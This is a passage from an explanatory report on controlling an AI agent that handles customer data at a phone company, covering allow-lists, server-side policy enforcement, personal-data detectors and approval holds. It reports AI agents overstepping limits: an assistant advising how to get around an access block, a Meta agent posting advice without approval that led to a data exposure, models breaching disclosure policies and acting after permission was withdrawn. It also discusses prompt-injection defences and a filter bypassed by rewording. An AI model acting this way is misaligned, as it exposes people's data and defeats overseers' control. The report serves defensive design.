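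The program in *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) instead rewrites the values. It can delete a value, make it less precise, replace it with an invented one or shorten it. In their example, a user wants the weather near her cancer doctor, and the agent gives the weather service the hospital's name and street address. The program changes these to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs.

Li and Xu measure exposure with a privacy cost. Each item of sensitive data that the program detects in a call contributes

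cost = *S* × *E* × *N*

where *S* is the item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, and *E* is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data contract. *N* is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does. The weather request contains a hospital name (4), a street address (3) and a postcode (3), so it costs 10. After the rewrite it costs 0.

In 307 calls by three older models, the program cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. Li and Xu report that every rewritten call remained valid, meaning only that it kept the right form and the fields the tool needed. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. The four failures all involved maps, where the program had deleted addresses the tasks needed. On 50 scenarios that they had not tailored to the program, only 60% of the rewrites were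 valid.

The savings also cover only the data that the program recognised. The basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an add-on for recognising names raised this to 73.9%. At the phone company, such a program would suit a courier's free-text box but not the reply to the customer, because she requested the exact numbers in her call list. Any rewriting should happen before the approver sees the payload.

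Li and Xu found privacy instructions much less effective than Fu and Fu did. Unnecessary personal data appeared in 81% to 88% of the calls without an instruction and in 36% to 76% with one, depending on the model. A company therefore cannot assume an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

### Other routes to the data

An allow-list restricts only the connection it covers. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes an incident, found by the security firm NordLayer, in which a company had apparently blocked its AI assistant from reading internal documents through the official connector. An employee asked the assistant whether a new access key would get around the block, and it did. TechRadar suggests the employee may simply have wanted convenience. To close this route, the company has to control who can create keys as well as what the connector permits.

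Files can also hold more than the agent needs. In a second NordLayer case, an engineer's project instructions sent a coding assistant to a settings file for one access key. The file also contained production passwords and a key to a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service. Limiting the assistant to that file would not have helped, so the company should have stored the access key it needed separately.

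Even an agent with no access to customer data can cause an exposure if people act on its advice. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. An employee followed the incorrect advice, which made sensitive company and user data visible to engineers without permission to see it. The exposure lasted more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, or nearly two according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

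Restricting the agent's access to data would not have prevented this, because the employee made the change. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach". Removing the agent's ability to post might have helped, though the engineer could have copied the bad answer into the forum himself. At the phone company, an agent without a sending tool could still write "identity confirmed, safe to email" in its notes, and a busy employee might then send the file from her own mailbox. The mail system also needs a rule against sending customer files outside the approval process.

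### How lists widen

People also weaken allow-lists by adding to them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), and users can write rules that let it run some of them without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

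Many of the rules were close to unlimited. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Permission to run any Python program allows almost anything, because such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not say whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those with rules. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to those with rules, about half did. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

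These users are mostly developers who set rules for their own work, whereas an administrator would control the phone company's list. Anthropic also published the figures, along with an experiment on human reviewers, to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. Still, both settings create similar pressure to widen access, because people complain about refusals but rarely about unnecessary permissions. If the agent fails on several family plans in one afternoon, the quickest fix is to give it access to all accounts.

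The company can make that repair harder. Someone outside the support team should approve each addition, and additions should expire after, say, 90 days unless someone renews them. The server can also reject entries that are too broad. Claude Code does something like this in its automatic mode, which ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

### What the list stops, misses and costs

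The list for case 4471 prevents the agent from emailing a stranger, opening a second customer's account or changing a contact address, however badly it misreads the request. A single mistake therefore cannot expose thousands of people. The list does not prevent the agent from acting on a court order that is too broad. If the agent has access to both phone lines, the list also does not block a draft that includes a flatmate's phone calls, because the agent can produce that draft using only permitted tool calls.

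Apart from the work of writing the list, the main drawback is that it blocks some tool calls the agent needs. If this happens in 5% of the phone company's 200 daily cases, an employee has to finish ten cases a day by hand, which takes two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Someone also has to update the list whenever the billing system changes or the company offers a new kind of plan. If the company does not set aside time for this work before launch, its staff will probably avoid it by allowing the agent more calls.

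## Enforcing the rules on the server

An allow-list can keep the agent out of a second customer's account, but it cannot check whether the customer has logged in, where a draft will go or what the attached file contains. These facts differ from case to case, so the company needs rules that apply every time the agent calls a tool. The server can enforce those rules by checking each call itself, whereas the model can fail to follow rules in its instructions.

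*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models broke an explicit disclosure policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions.

Instructions also tend to take effect only after the model has received protected data. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) gave agents six written rules about handling data. With the rules, the share of final answers containing a protected value word for word fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The agents mostly read the values and then left them out of their answers, and an agent that has read a value can still enter it into another tool.

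### One call through the enforcement point

The server handles each tool call at the enforcement point in four steps:

1. **Intercept.** The server stops the call. The billing system accepts calls only from the enforcement point, so the agent cannot go around it.
2. **Attach facts.** The server adds what the company knows about the call: who delegated the task, which case it belongs to, what class of data it involves and who would receive the data.
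3. **Evaluate.** A program compares these facts with the written rules.
4. **Decide.** The server allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.

The server should take its facts from the company's own systems. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for such a checkpoint, treats the agent's stated purpose as untrusted because the model supplies it. If a call includes the note "customer verified", the server should ignore it and check the login record. *AgentCap* also checks where a value came from. It can allow a payment to someone the user named, but it rejects a recipient who appears only in a document the agent read. At the phone company, the same check would reject a new delivery address that appears only in an attachment.

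The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds two other facts that can help: whether staff can undo the action and how much the agent has already done in the session. The book tests a sample policy for a purchasing agent on 84 combinations of action, value and source of the instruction. The policy allowed 7, sent 42 to a person and refused 35, which shows that cautious rules can quickly create a lot of work for approvers. The combinations were not drawn from real traffic, so the counts do not predict how many calls would need review.

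Companies can buy an enforcement point that sits between the agent and its tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) put one on general sale in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS says it blocks everything by default. It allows or denies each call, but Millstone and colleagues found no way in its documentation to hold a call for approval. A company that uses it could build the hold separately by letting the agent save drafts and having the server refuse to send any payload without a recorded approval.

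### A policy for the phone company

A short policy for customers' own requests might read as follows. Police orders would need their own rules.

```
Refuse every call unless a rule below allows or holds it.

1. ALLOW reading a record if it belongs to the account in the case,
   the customer has logged in, and the dates match her request.
2. HOLD a draft for one approver if the customer has logged in
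   and the draft goes to the address on file for her account.
3. HOLD a draft for two approvers if it meets rule 2 and contains
   message contents, a location or more than one person's records.
4. REFUSE a draft if it contains a government ID number,
   a financial account number or a password.
5. REFUSE a call if a fact that the rules need is missing.

If several rules apply, the strictest one wins.
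```

The server would decide three calls like this:

| Call | Facts the server attaches | Rules that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read line A's calls for March, case 4471 | Customer logged in; her own line; she requested March | 1 | Allow |
| Save a draft with those calls, case 4471 | Customer logged in; one person's call records; address on file | 2 | Hold for one approver |
| Save a draft with the whole account record, case 4502 | Customer logged in; name, address and Social Security number; address on file | 2 and 4 | Refuse |

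In case 4502, the customer asked for everything the company holds about her, and the agent attached the whole record. Rule 2 alone would have held the draft for an approver, who might have missed the number among 40 other fields. If the agent removes the number and saves the draft again, the server holds the new draft for approval under rule 2.

The company has to decide how much to tell the agent when the server refuses a call. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the agent learns only that the call failed, so it cannot work out the rules from the error messages. But it also cannot learn which field to remove, so an employee may have to finish the case. If a ban is already written in public law, naming the field reveals little and saves work.

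### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data designed Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which keeps the rules outside the agent's reach and applies them to both the agent's calls and the data returned. Before a call goes through, the server can refuse it, hold it or narrow it. Before the agent sees the returned records, the server can drop some of them, remove fields or mask values. The agent could then work with a customer's call list without receiving the phone's location.

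The rules come in two layers. The data's owner, such as the head of billing, writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do. The team that builds an agent can write an agent policy, which can only narrow the owner's. Suppose the owner permits 12 months of calls with the date, length and number. The support agent's policy permits three months and lists the date, number and location. The agent gets what both policies permit:

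- Period: min(12, 3) = 3 months
- Fields: {date, length, number} ∩ {date, number, location} = {date, number}

The server leaves out the location even though the agent policy lists it. Likewise, if one policy allows a call and the other holds it, the server holds it. The support team can therefore make its agent safer without asking anyone, but it cannot give the agent data that the owner withheld.

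OBPE's rules use Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for writing permissions. Cedar refuses a request if no rule matches it, and a single "forbid" rule outweighs any number of "permit" rules, as AWS explains. Cedar has no decision for "hold", so Millstone and colleagues attach extra instructions to its rules. In their style, rule 2 would look roughly like this:

```
@transform("defer")
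@approver("privacy_team")
@defer_timeout("86400")
permit (principal, action == Action::"save_draft", resource is Draft)
when { resource.customer_logged_in &&
       resource.recipient == resource.address_on_file };
```

The first line turns the permission into a hold. The second sets who may decide, and the third sets a time limit of 86,400 seconds (one day), after which the hold becomes a refusal. The approver in this example is a team, so the server would still have to record which member decided.

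Millstone and colleagues prove three things about such policies:

- The order of the rules does not change the decision.
- Once the owner has permitted something, adding a restriction never gives the agent more.
- No agent policy can exceed the owner's ceiling.

The proofs work because the system combines restrictions by taking the smallest limit, the fields common to every list, and the strictest decision. The order of the restrictions doesn't affect the result, and adding another can only make the result stricter or leave it unchanged.

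The proofs hold only under five conditions:

1. The platform, not the agent, says which agent is calling, and every call and response passes through the enforcement point.
2. The rules and facts stay fixed while the server decides, and a call that no owner rule permits is refused.
3. Filters combine with "and", so a record must pass all of them.
4. The server removes a field from an update only if leaving it out keeps the stored value unchanged.
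5. A held call sends nothing, and an approval covers only the exact copy that the approver saw.

The proofs also don't show whether the owner chose a sensible ceiling. If the head of billing permits location data by mistake, OBPE will still enforce that ceiling.

### How OBPE performed

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE with four AI models on 71 tasks in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The whole study had 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, all the agents had the same six written rules, and half of the agents also had OBPE.

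| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three security failures below | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0% |
| Requested task completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

An AI judge scored the last two rows, and a second judge found the same pattern. Some of the 71 tasks were variants of each other. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

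Agents completed fewer tasks with OBPE partly because it refused or held requests in 12 of the 71 tasks under its rules, and the judge counted all 12 as incomplete. Agents completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE trimmed the request or the data, and 90% of the five in which it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

The most useful result for the phone company may be how much each kind of rule helped. With one model, rules about which records the agent could open prevented failures in only 46.7% of trials. Also removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking certain edits raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as passwords in free text raised it to 100%. A company that checks only whether the agent has opened the right account would therefore still leave many failures unprevented.

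When Millstone and colleagues had a second model read each of the agent's messages and replace unsafe ones, 58.6% of trials still failed, compared with none under OBPE. By the time the second model saw a message, the agent had already read the data or made the change. The checks also took 930 more model calls.

OBPE did not stop agents from working out hidden values. In four of 1,065 trials, the agent's final answer contained a protected email address it had never seen, which it had built from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden field and reported how many records matched. At the phone company, hiding a customer's street would not help much if the agent could search for customers by street.

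The tests barely cover human approval. Millstone and colleagues state that they did not evaluate durable human approval, in which a held call waits safely and goes ahead once someone approves it. The program they released can hold a call but cannot send it after approval, and only two of the 71 tasks led to a hold. Redpanda's production system does have durable approval, but they report no results from it. The tests therefore provide good evidence for refusing calls and trimming data, at least in simulated office software, but not for holding calls.

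### Using a model to establish the facts

OBPE relies on facts that a program can read directly, such as a field's name. Other useful facts are expressed in ordinary language, and a model can help extract them. In *ActGov*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a model answers narrow questions, such as whether a recipient's name came from an untrusted document, by choosing from fixed values. Fixed rules then decide whether the call goes ahead. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model similarly classifies a call as directly serving the user's goal, supporting it or not fitting it, and written rules determine the outcome.

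A model also drafts ActGov's rules before the system goes live, using descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks and records of earlier failures. A program called Z3 then searches for any combination of facts that would satisfy the rules but violate a safety requirement. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final set.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against prompt injection. On the AgentDyn test, these attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of runs without protection, depending on the model, and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On a second test, AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the success rate from 3.1–6.9% to zero.

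This protection reduced task completion more for some models than for others. On AgentDyn tasks without attacks, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% without ActGov and 60% with it, while Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% either way. When Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-v4-pro rules developed for AgentDojo, it completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks. The phone company therefore can't assume that rules written for its sales agent will work for its records agent.

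Human review may also matter when the rules are written. In a scaled-down version without it, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of the tasks, depending on which model had drafted the rules. That version also used fewer examples and rounds of revision, so the missing review may explain only part of the drop.

The weak point is where the model supplies a fact. If the model labels a paragraph "about the customer" when it is about her sister, the fixed rules will consistently rely on the wrong label. Z3 cannot catch this error because it checks the rules, not the paragraph.

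### Checking code before it runs

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools in a row. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system built at IBM for such an agent. Its tool-approval policies scan the code for sensitive tools before it runs. If the scan finds one, the system pauses until a person approves, unless the company has switched on automatic approval.

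In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and an early filter blocks the request. They then suppose that someone gets past the filter by rewording the request. The agent writes code to delete a database, the scan finds the delete call, and the system waits for a person to approve it.

Shlomov and colleagues report that the policy system as a whole raised success rates on 27 insurance customer-care tasks by 15 to 26 percentage points across three models. One model went from 75% to 100%. On 26 back-office tasks, success rates rose by 18.5 to 37.7 points. The system also increased the amount of text the models processed, from 2.7 million tokens (word fragments) to 8.8 million in the worst case.

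These gains are not evidence that the approval step works, because none of the policies tested required approval. Shlomov and colleagues tested five policies separately on the back-office tasks, and success rose from 46.2% with none to 78.2% with all five. Four gave the agent better instructions for particular kinds of question, and the fifth warned it about unreliable tools.

Scanning has a clear advantage for customer data because an approver can see a whole sequence of steps before the first one happens. But the scan may miss a tool if the code chooses which one to call only as it runs. The phone company should therefore check each call at the enforcement point, even if someone has approved the code.

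### What fixed rules cannot decide

Suppose the customer in case 4502 also has a note on her account: "Her sister is staying with her after an operation, please call before noon." The customer is entitled to her own data, but the note also describes her sister's health. No fixed rule can reliably detect that the note concerns a third party, let alone determine whether sending it would harm the sister.

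Many written policies contain points that a program cannot test. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an attempt to turn a 56-point policy for a medical agent into Cedar rules. The rules cover only the testable points. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules because applying them meant judging the agent's wording.

The company could have a model label each paragraph and let the rules act on the label. This is safest if a label can only make the outcome stricter. For example, the rules could require a second approver for a paragraph labeled "concerns a third party". One approver would still read every other draft, so a paragraph wrongly labeled "does not concern a third party" would never be released without human review.

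Even better rule-checking software cannot enforce a requirement that nobody put in the policy. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker whose core is mathematically proven to work correctly, but the checker still has this limit, and labelling arbitrary text is outside its scope. Rules that judge one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

### What the rules cost

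Wrong refusals are the most visible drawback. The company can estimate how common they will be before launch by running the rules without enforcing them, which Amazon's product supports with a log-only mode. At 200 requests a day, a trial of 20 working days would cover 4,000 cases. If the rules would have refused 80 drafts that staff correctly released, that is four a day. At 15 minutes each, finishing them by hand would take an employee an hour a day.

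The rules also depend on correct labels. Rule 4 works only if the server can identify which fields hold ID numbers, and many tools do not describe the data they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of tools on 100 popular open-source servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools described their data. For the rest, a company has to write the descriptions itself and keep them up to date.

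Labels can break without anyone noticing. If the billing team renames the field "ssn" to "tax_id", rule 4 may stop matching it, and the draft in case 4502 would go to an approver with the Social Security number still in it. The server should therefore refuse any draft with an unlabelled field until someone classifies the field. A routine update to the billing system could then stop every draft for a morning, so the billing team needs to announce such changes in advance.

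The checks also add some delay. OBPE makes no extra model calls, though Millstone and colleagues do not claim that it runs without delay. ActGov needs a model to read the context when a rule depends on what a text means. For a customer with a one-month legal deadline, either delay is trivial compared with the wait for an approver.

### Who may change the rules

Separation of duties should apply to changes to the policy as well as to each release. An approver's mistake releases one bad payload, but changing "hold" to "allow" in rule 2 could release every ordinary draft from then on without an approver seeing it. A dishonest employee could make that change to get one customer's file without having to fool an approver, and an honest employee could make it through a typing error.

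The company could handle a change in four steps:

1. An employee proposes the new rule and gives a reason.
2. The server runs the old and new rules on several thousand past cases and lists every decision that differs.
3. A second person, from outside the team that wants the change, reviews the list and approves or refuses.
4. The server saves the new version with both names and keeps the old one, so that staff can restore it.

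The list of changed decisions matters because a valid rule may not do what its author intended. Amazon's product can turn a plain-English sentence into a Cedar rule, which helps compliance officers who do not program, but "customers can receive their own records" could become a rule that skips the hold. Software can find rules that contradict each other, as Millstone and colleagues note, but it cannot tell whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. A reviewer who sees that 3,000 past drafts would have gone out without approval will spot the problem.

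If staff discover a leak at night, one authorised person should be able to add a restriction immediately, since it cannot give the agent more access. The second person can review it in the morning, but should do so sooner if it affects police orders, because the restriction could make the company miss an eight-hour deadline. A new permission should always wait for the second person, even if the support team has a backlog.

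Darapaneni and colleagues propose that a governance council, not a developer, control the thresholds that determine when an action needs review. At a smaller company, the privacy officer and the head of billing could share this job. The company also has to prevent indirect changes to the policy. If it keeps the policy in the same code repository as its other software, a coding agent with access to that repository could change the rules.

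Payloads already on hold need attention when a rule changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what the approval covered. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as a changed script or a tightened policy. The paper proposes checking that the approval is still current when the action takes effect.

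Redpanda's production system ties each approval to a version of the policy, but the program that Millstone and colleagues released keeps old holds when the policy changes. If the phone company bans location data on Tuesday, a file containing it that was approved on Monday but not yet sent should fail the new rule. The server should therefore recheck all waiting payloads after every policy change, and again just before releasing each one.

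## Flagging a release and holding it back

Under the phone company's policy, the server holds every draft that contains personal data until someone approves it. Most of these drafts are fine, but an approver cannot tell from a list of case numbers which ones aren't, so flags mark the drafts that need a closer look.

Like a model's labels in the server's rules, flags should only add checks, such as review by a specialist or a second approver.

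### What raises a flag

| Source of the flag | Example at the phone company | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The customer's email address changed within the last 14 days | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Personal-data detector | A note on the account mentions her sister's operation | Ordinary-looking data about the wrong customer |
| Mismatch between request and draft | She requested March, and the file starts in February | Requests that the agent and the check misread in the same way |
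| Unusual volume | The same person requests a fifth file in a week | A single small wrong release |
| Doubt about the requester | She logs in from a new device in another country | An impostor who passes the checks |
| The agent's own uncertainty | The agent reports that two accounts match the name | Mistakes the agent is confident about |

Nearly every correct reply contains a name, an address or a phone number, so a detector that flagged all personal data would flag almost all 200 drafts. The server should first exclude expected data, such as the customer's own name and the call list she requested, and flag only the rest.

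The server compares the data the customer requested with the data in the draft to find anything the draft should not contain and anything it lacks. For example, if a customer requests the March calls on line A and the draft has the March calls on lines A and B, the server flags the draft because it includes line B's calls.

The server can take *R* straight from a form, but a model has to work *R* out from an email. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests models on the similar task of finding all the personal data in a text and then picking out the items needed to answer a question. The model that builds *R* should not see the agent's draft or notes, because it might repeat any misreading in them.

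The system should record any doubts the agent has about a release, but it should never skip a check because the agent is confident. *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security vendor Arcjet, recommends choosing which actions to hold by their consequences rather than the model's confidence.

The program that raises flags can also break. If Arcjet's basic check hits an error, it allows the action and returns an error code with the permission. Arcjet's sample code stops when it finds that error. If a company left that line out, its drafts would arrive without flags whenever the service went down, as if they had passed the check. The server should treat a missing result as a flag.

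### How accurate detectors are

Recall is the share of target items that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. A detector that marked every word would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Both numbers depend heavily on the text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests OpenAI's free model for finding personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) gives results for Presidio, a free program that Microsoft originally developed. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) gives the precision of pattern rules for phone numbers.

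| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Invented general texts | 86% | 85% |
| Privacy Filter | English customer-support messages | 46% | 84% |
| Privacy Filter | English financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring chats | 25% | 75% |
| Pattern rules for phone numbers | A large collection of web and other text | About 30% | Not measured |

The customer-support messages are most like the phone company's drafts. The filter found 84% of the personal data in those messages, but more than half of its detections were wrong. It did well on email addresses and phone numbers and badly on names and street addresses, which vary much more.

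Strict scoring explains part of this. Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it began and ended at the right character, so "Mill Lane" instead of "14 Mill Lane" was an error. That hardly matters for a flag, because the approver will read the whole line. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) scored the same filter both ways on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.17 with exact scoring and 0.51 when any overlap with the right label counted.

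Vats and colleagues also found that an overall score can hide the worst failures. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items but only 7% of the most sensitive, such as medical details and religion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose AI model, found 77% of the most sensitive items. Of the items that appeared only in part, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number, Presidio found 2% and Claude found 84%.

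Presidio did far better in a test reported in *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), finding all 900 items in 100 invented résumés. But the résumés all had the same layout and used only ten first names, ten last names and five referees, and the researchers had added their own rules for addresses and dates of birth. Pattern rules without a language model found 88.9% of the items, missing only the 100 referee names. That gap would be a problem for the phone company, because the data it should leave out often belongs to third parties.

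A detector's score also depends on how personal data is defined. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) set four detectors so that each wrongly reported a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On one set of test texts, the four then found between 81% and 95% of phone numbers. The same output from Hsu and Berlin's detector, built at Cisco, included 92% of Social Security numbers under their definition and 24% under the test set's original one. The original labels included many numbers with nothing nearby to show what they were. To compare detectors, a company should have its staff label a few hundred of its own drafts and test the detectors on those.

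All these figures count single items, whereas the phone company releases whole files. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), an evaluation of software that hides race-related details in case records from prosecutors, counts a record as a failure if the software misses one item in 10,000 words. Suppose a draft mentions the customer's sister five times, and a detector finds each mention with a probability of 60%, independently of the others:

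- It finds all five with a probability of 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.
- It finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

Detectors are therefore much better at flagging a draft for human review than at cleaning it for release. The 99% is too high, though, because a detector that misses the sister's name the first time will probably miss it the other four times.

### The phone company's 28 flags

Suppose all the phone company's sources of flags together catch 90% of the 10 wrong drafts and also flag 10% of the 190 good ones.

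| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good drafts | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The recall is 9/10, or 90%, and the precision is 9/28, or 32%. An approver finds an error in about a third of flagged drafts, but in only one of the 172 unflagged drafts. If the company released unflagged drafts without review, it would make about one wrong release a day.

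Precision falls as the agent improves. If only 2 of the 200 drafts were wrong, the same system would flag about 22 drafts, about 20 of them good. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of web links sent by text message, a model flagged 1,916 of 87,080 screens as showing personal data, and human reviewers confirmed 553 of those flags (29%). They confirmed only 148 of 1,958 flags (8%) in the data behind the pages. The model often mistook company contact details for personal data in that data, despite instructions to ignore them. The phone company can prevent that mistake by listing its own phone numbers and addresses as exceptions.

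A company can set a detector to flag more drafts or fewer. With fewer flags, the phone company might catch 8 of the 10 wrong drafts and flag only 6 good ones. More than half of the flagged drafts would then contain an error, but two wrong drafts would reach approvers without a flag. OpenAI's filter has settings for this trade-off. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn users not to treat text as safe to release just because the filter left it unmarked, and recommend keeping human review for sensitive work.

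The 90% is the least certain number in the example, because the studies above measured how often detectors find personal data, not how often flags catch wrong releases. A file about the wrong Maria Lopez contains the same kinds of data as the correct one, so a detector can't distinguish them.

### From draft to release

The server tracks each payload through seven states and decides who may cause each change.

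| State | Meaning | Who can put the payload in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The agent can still change it | The agent |
| Staged | The server has frozen the content, recipient and channel, and is checking for flags | The server, once the agent submits the draft |
| Held | The payload is waiting for a decision | The server |
| Approved | As many named approvers as the policy requires have agreed | Named approvers |
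| Refused | This payload will not go out | A named approver, or the server if a rule forbids it |
| Expired | A time limit passed | The server |
| Released | The payload has left the company | The program that sends approved payloads |

The refused, expired and released states are final, so trying again requires a new draft. An approved payload can still expire before release, and it goes back to held if a later check raises a new doubt.

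The server keeps staged payloads in storage that the agent can't read or change, and only the separate sending program has a key to the mail system.

The agent gets a short answer, such as "held", and a reference number. Without an answer, it may assume an error and submit the draft again. Arcjet recommends telling the user too, because a request that stalls without explanation looks like a bug. The message to the user should be neutral so that, if the company is holding the file because it doubts who is asking, an impostor doesn't learn which detail looked wrong.

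Keeping the agent informed also makes it less likely to act without permission. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the paper on outdated approvals, reports a test in which permission, or a fact it depended on, changed midway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without valid permission in 25 of 36 runs when it wasn't notified and in one of 36 when it was. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, still went ahead in 15 of 36 runs when a notice was sent, mostly because it had submitted its change before the notice could arrive. The server therefore has to refuse any action that lacks valid permission, whatever the agent knows.

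### Surviving a restart

A hold can last for days, and servers restart more often than that. If a program keeps its list of waiting payloads only in memory, a restart erases the list. A durable workflow saves each step to permanent storage and, after a restart, continues from the last saved step.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes two ways to hold an agent's action until a person approves it. In one, a workflow can wait months or longer for approval without keeping an agent running. In the other, which suits agents that write code, the platform records the tool call and its arguments before the tool runs. After approval, it reruns the code, using logged results for the steps already finished, and then makes the approved call. Pending approvals survive even if the platform shuts the agent down.

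The phone company would need to change two things in Cloudflare's sample code, which handles expense claims. The sample approves a workflow by its number and doesn't check whether the content has changed. It also accepts the approver's name as text from the calling program, and the example button fills in "admin". A release system should take the name from the approver's login.

### Tying the approval to the payload

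The server can tie each approval to one exact payload with a hash, a short code that it computes from the payload. The same payload always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a different one, so the hash works as a fingerprint. The server computes it from the content, recipient and channel together and stores it with the approval:

```
Case:         4510, draft 1
Fingerprint:  9c41 7be2 ... e07b
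Approved by:  Dana Reed, 10:02
Valid until:  14:02 the same day
Uses:         1
```

Suppose that in case 4510 the agent has access to both lines on an account. Dana Reed approves a file with 84 of the customer's calls at 10:02. At 10:05 a colleague notices that the last week of March is missing and has the agent rebuild the file, but the agent also includes the flatmate's calls. If Reed's approval applies to the case, the server sends a file that nobody has reviewed, and the log lists her as the approver. If her approval applies to the file's fingerprint, the new file doesn't match, and the server holds it for a new decision.

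According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, agent frameworks differ in how they match a human's decision to the tool call awaiting approval. LangChain's approval feature matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list and does not check for outside changes when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

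A fingerprint protects only what the server includes in it. If the payload is an email with a download link, the fingerprint also has to cover the linked file, since someone could replace the file without changing the email. If the release needs two approvers, both have to approve the same fingerprint. Otherwise Reed could approve the first version and a colleague the second, and the server would count two approvals for a file that only one person had seen.

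Each approval should also work only once, so that nobody can use it to send the file again later. *Agenra* describes a system that uses up the approval even if the sending tool fails. An approver may then have to approve the same file twice because of a mail fault, but this is safer than an automatic retry, because the server may not know whether the file was sent before the connection broke.

Some facts can change while the payload stays the same. If the customer calls at 11:00 to report that someone has taken over her email account, the fingerprint still matches, but the file must not go to that account. The server's last check before release should therefore cover the approval and the address as well as the policy.

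The same paper tested this final check on three customer-service tasks: changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order. The test withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Without the check, four of the five models made the change in all three tasks, and the standard scoring counted each one as a success. With the check, no unauthorised change went through. In separate speed tests, the added controls took less than a millisecond on average.

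### When nobody answers

If an approver doesn't respond, the agent must not release the data. Arcjet recommends rejecting the request by default when time runs out, but accepts automatic approval for some low-stakes actions. Releasing personal data should not be one of those exceptions, because the company cannot undo it.

Even after a payload expires, the customer has a right to an answer by the legal deadline. The server should close the payload but keep the request open, and pass it to another approver early enough to meet that deadline. If the new approver takes over after a week, the agent should prepare a new draft, since the customer's details may have changed.

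Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. For an emergency police order with an eight-hour deadline, the reminder would come halfway through and the manager would hear about it 16 hours too late. A company should instead count back from each deadline. The phone company might use these hypothetical times:

| Step | Customer's request, one month | Emergency police order, eight hours |
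|---|---|---|
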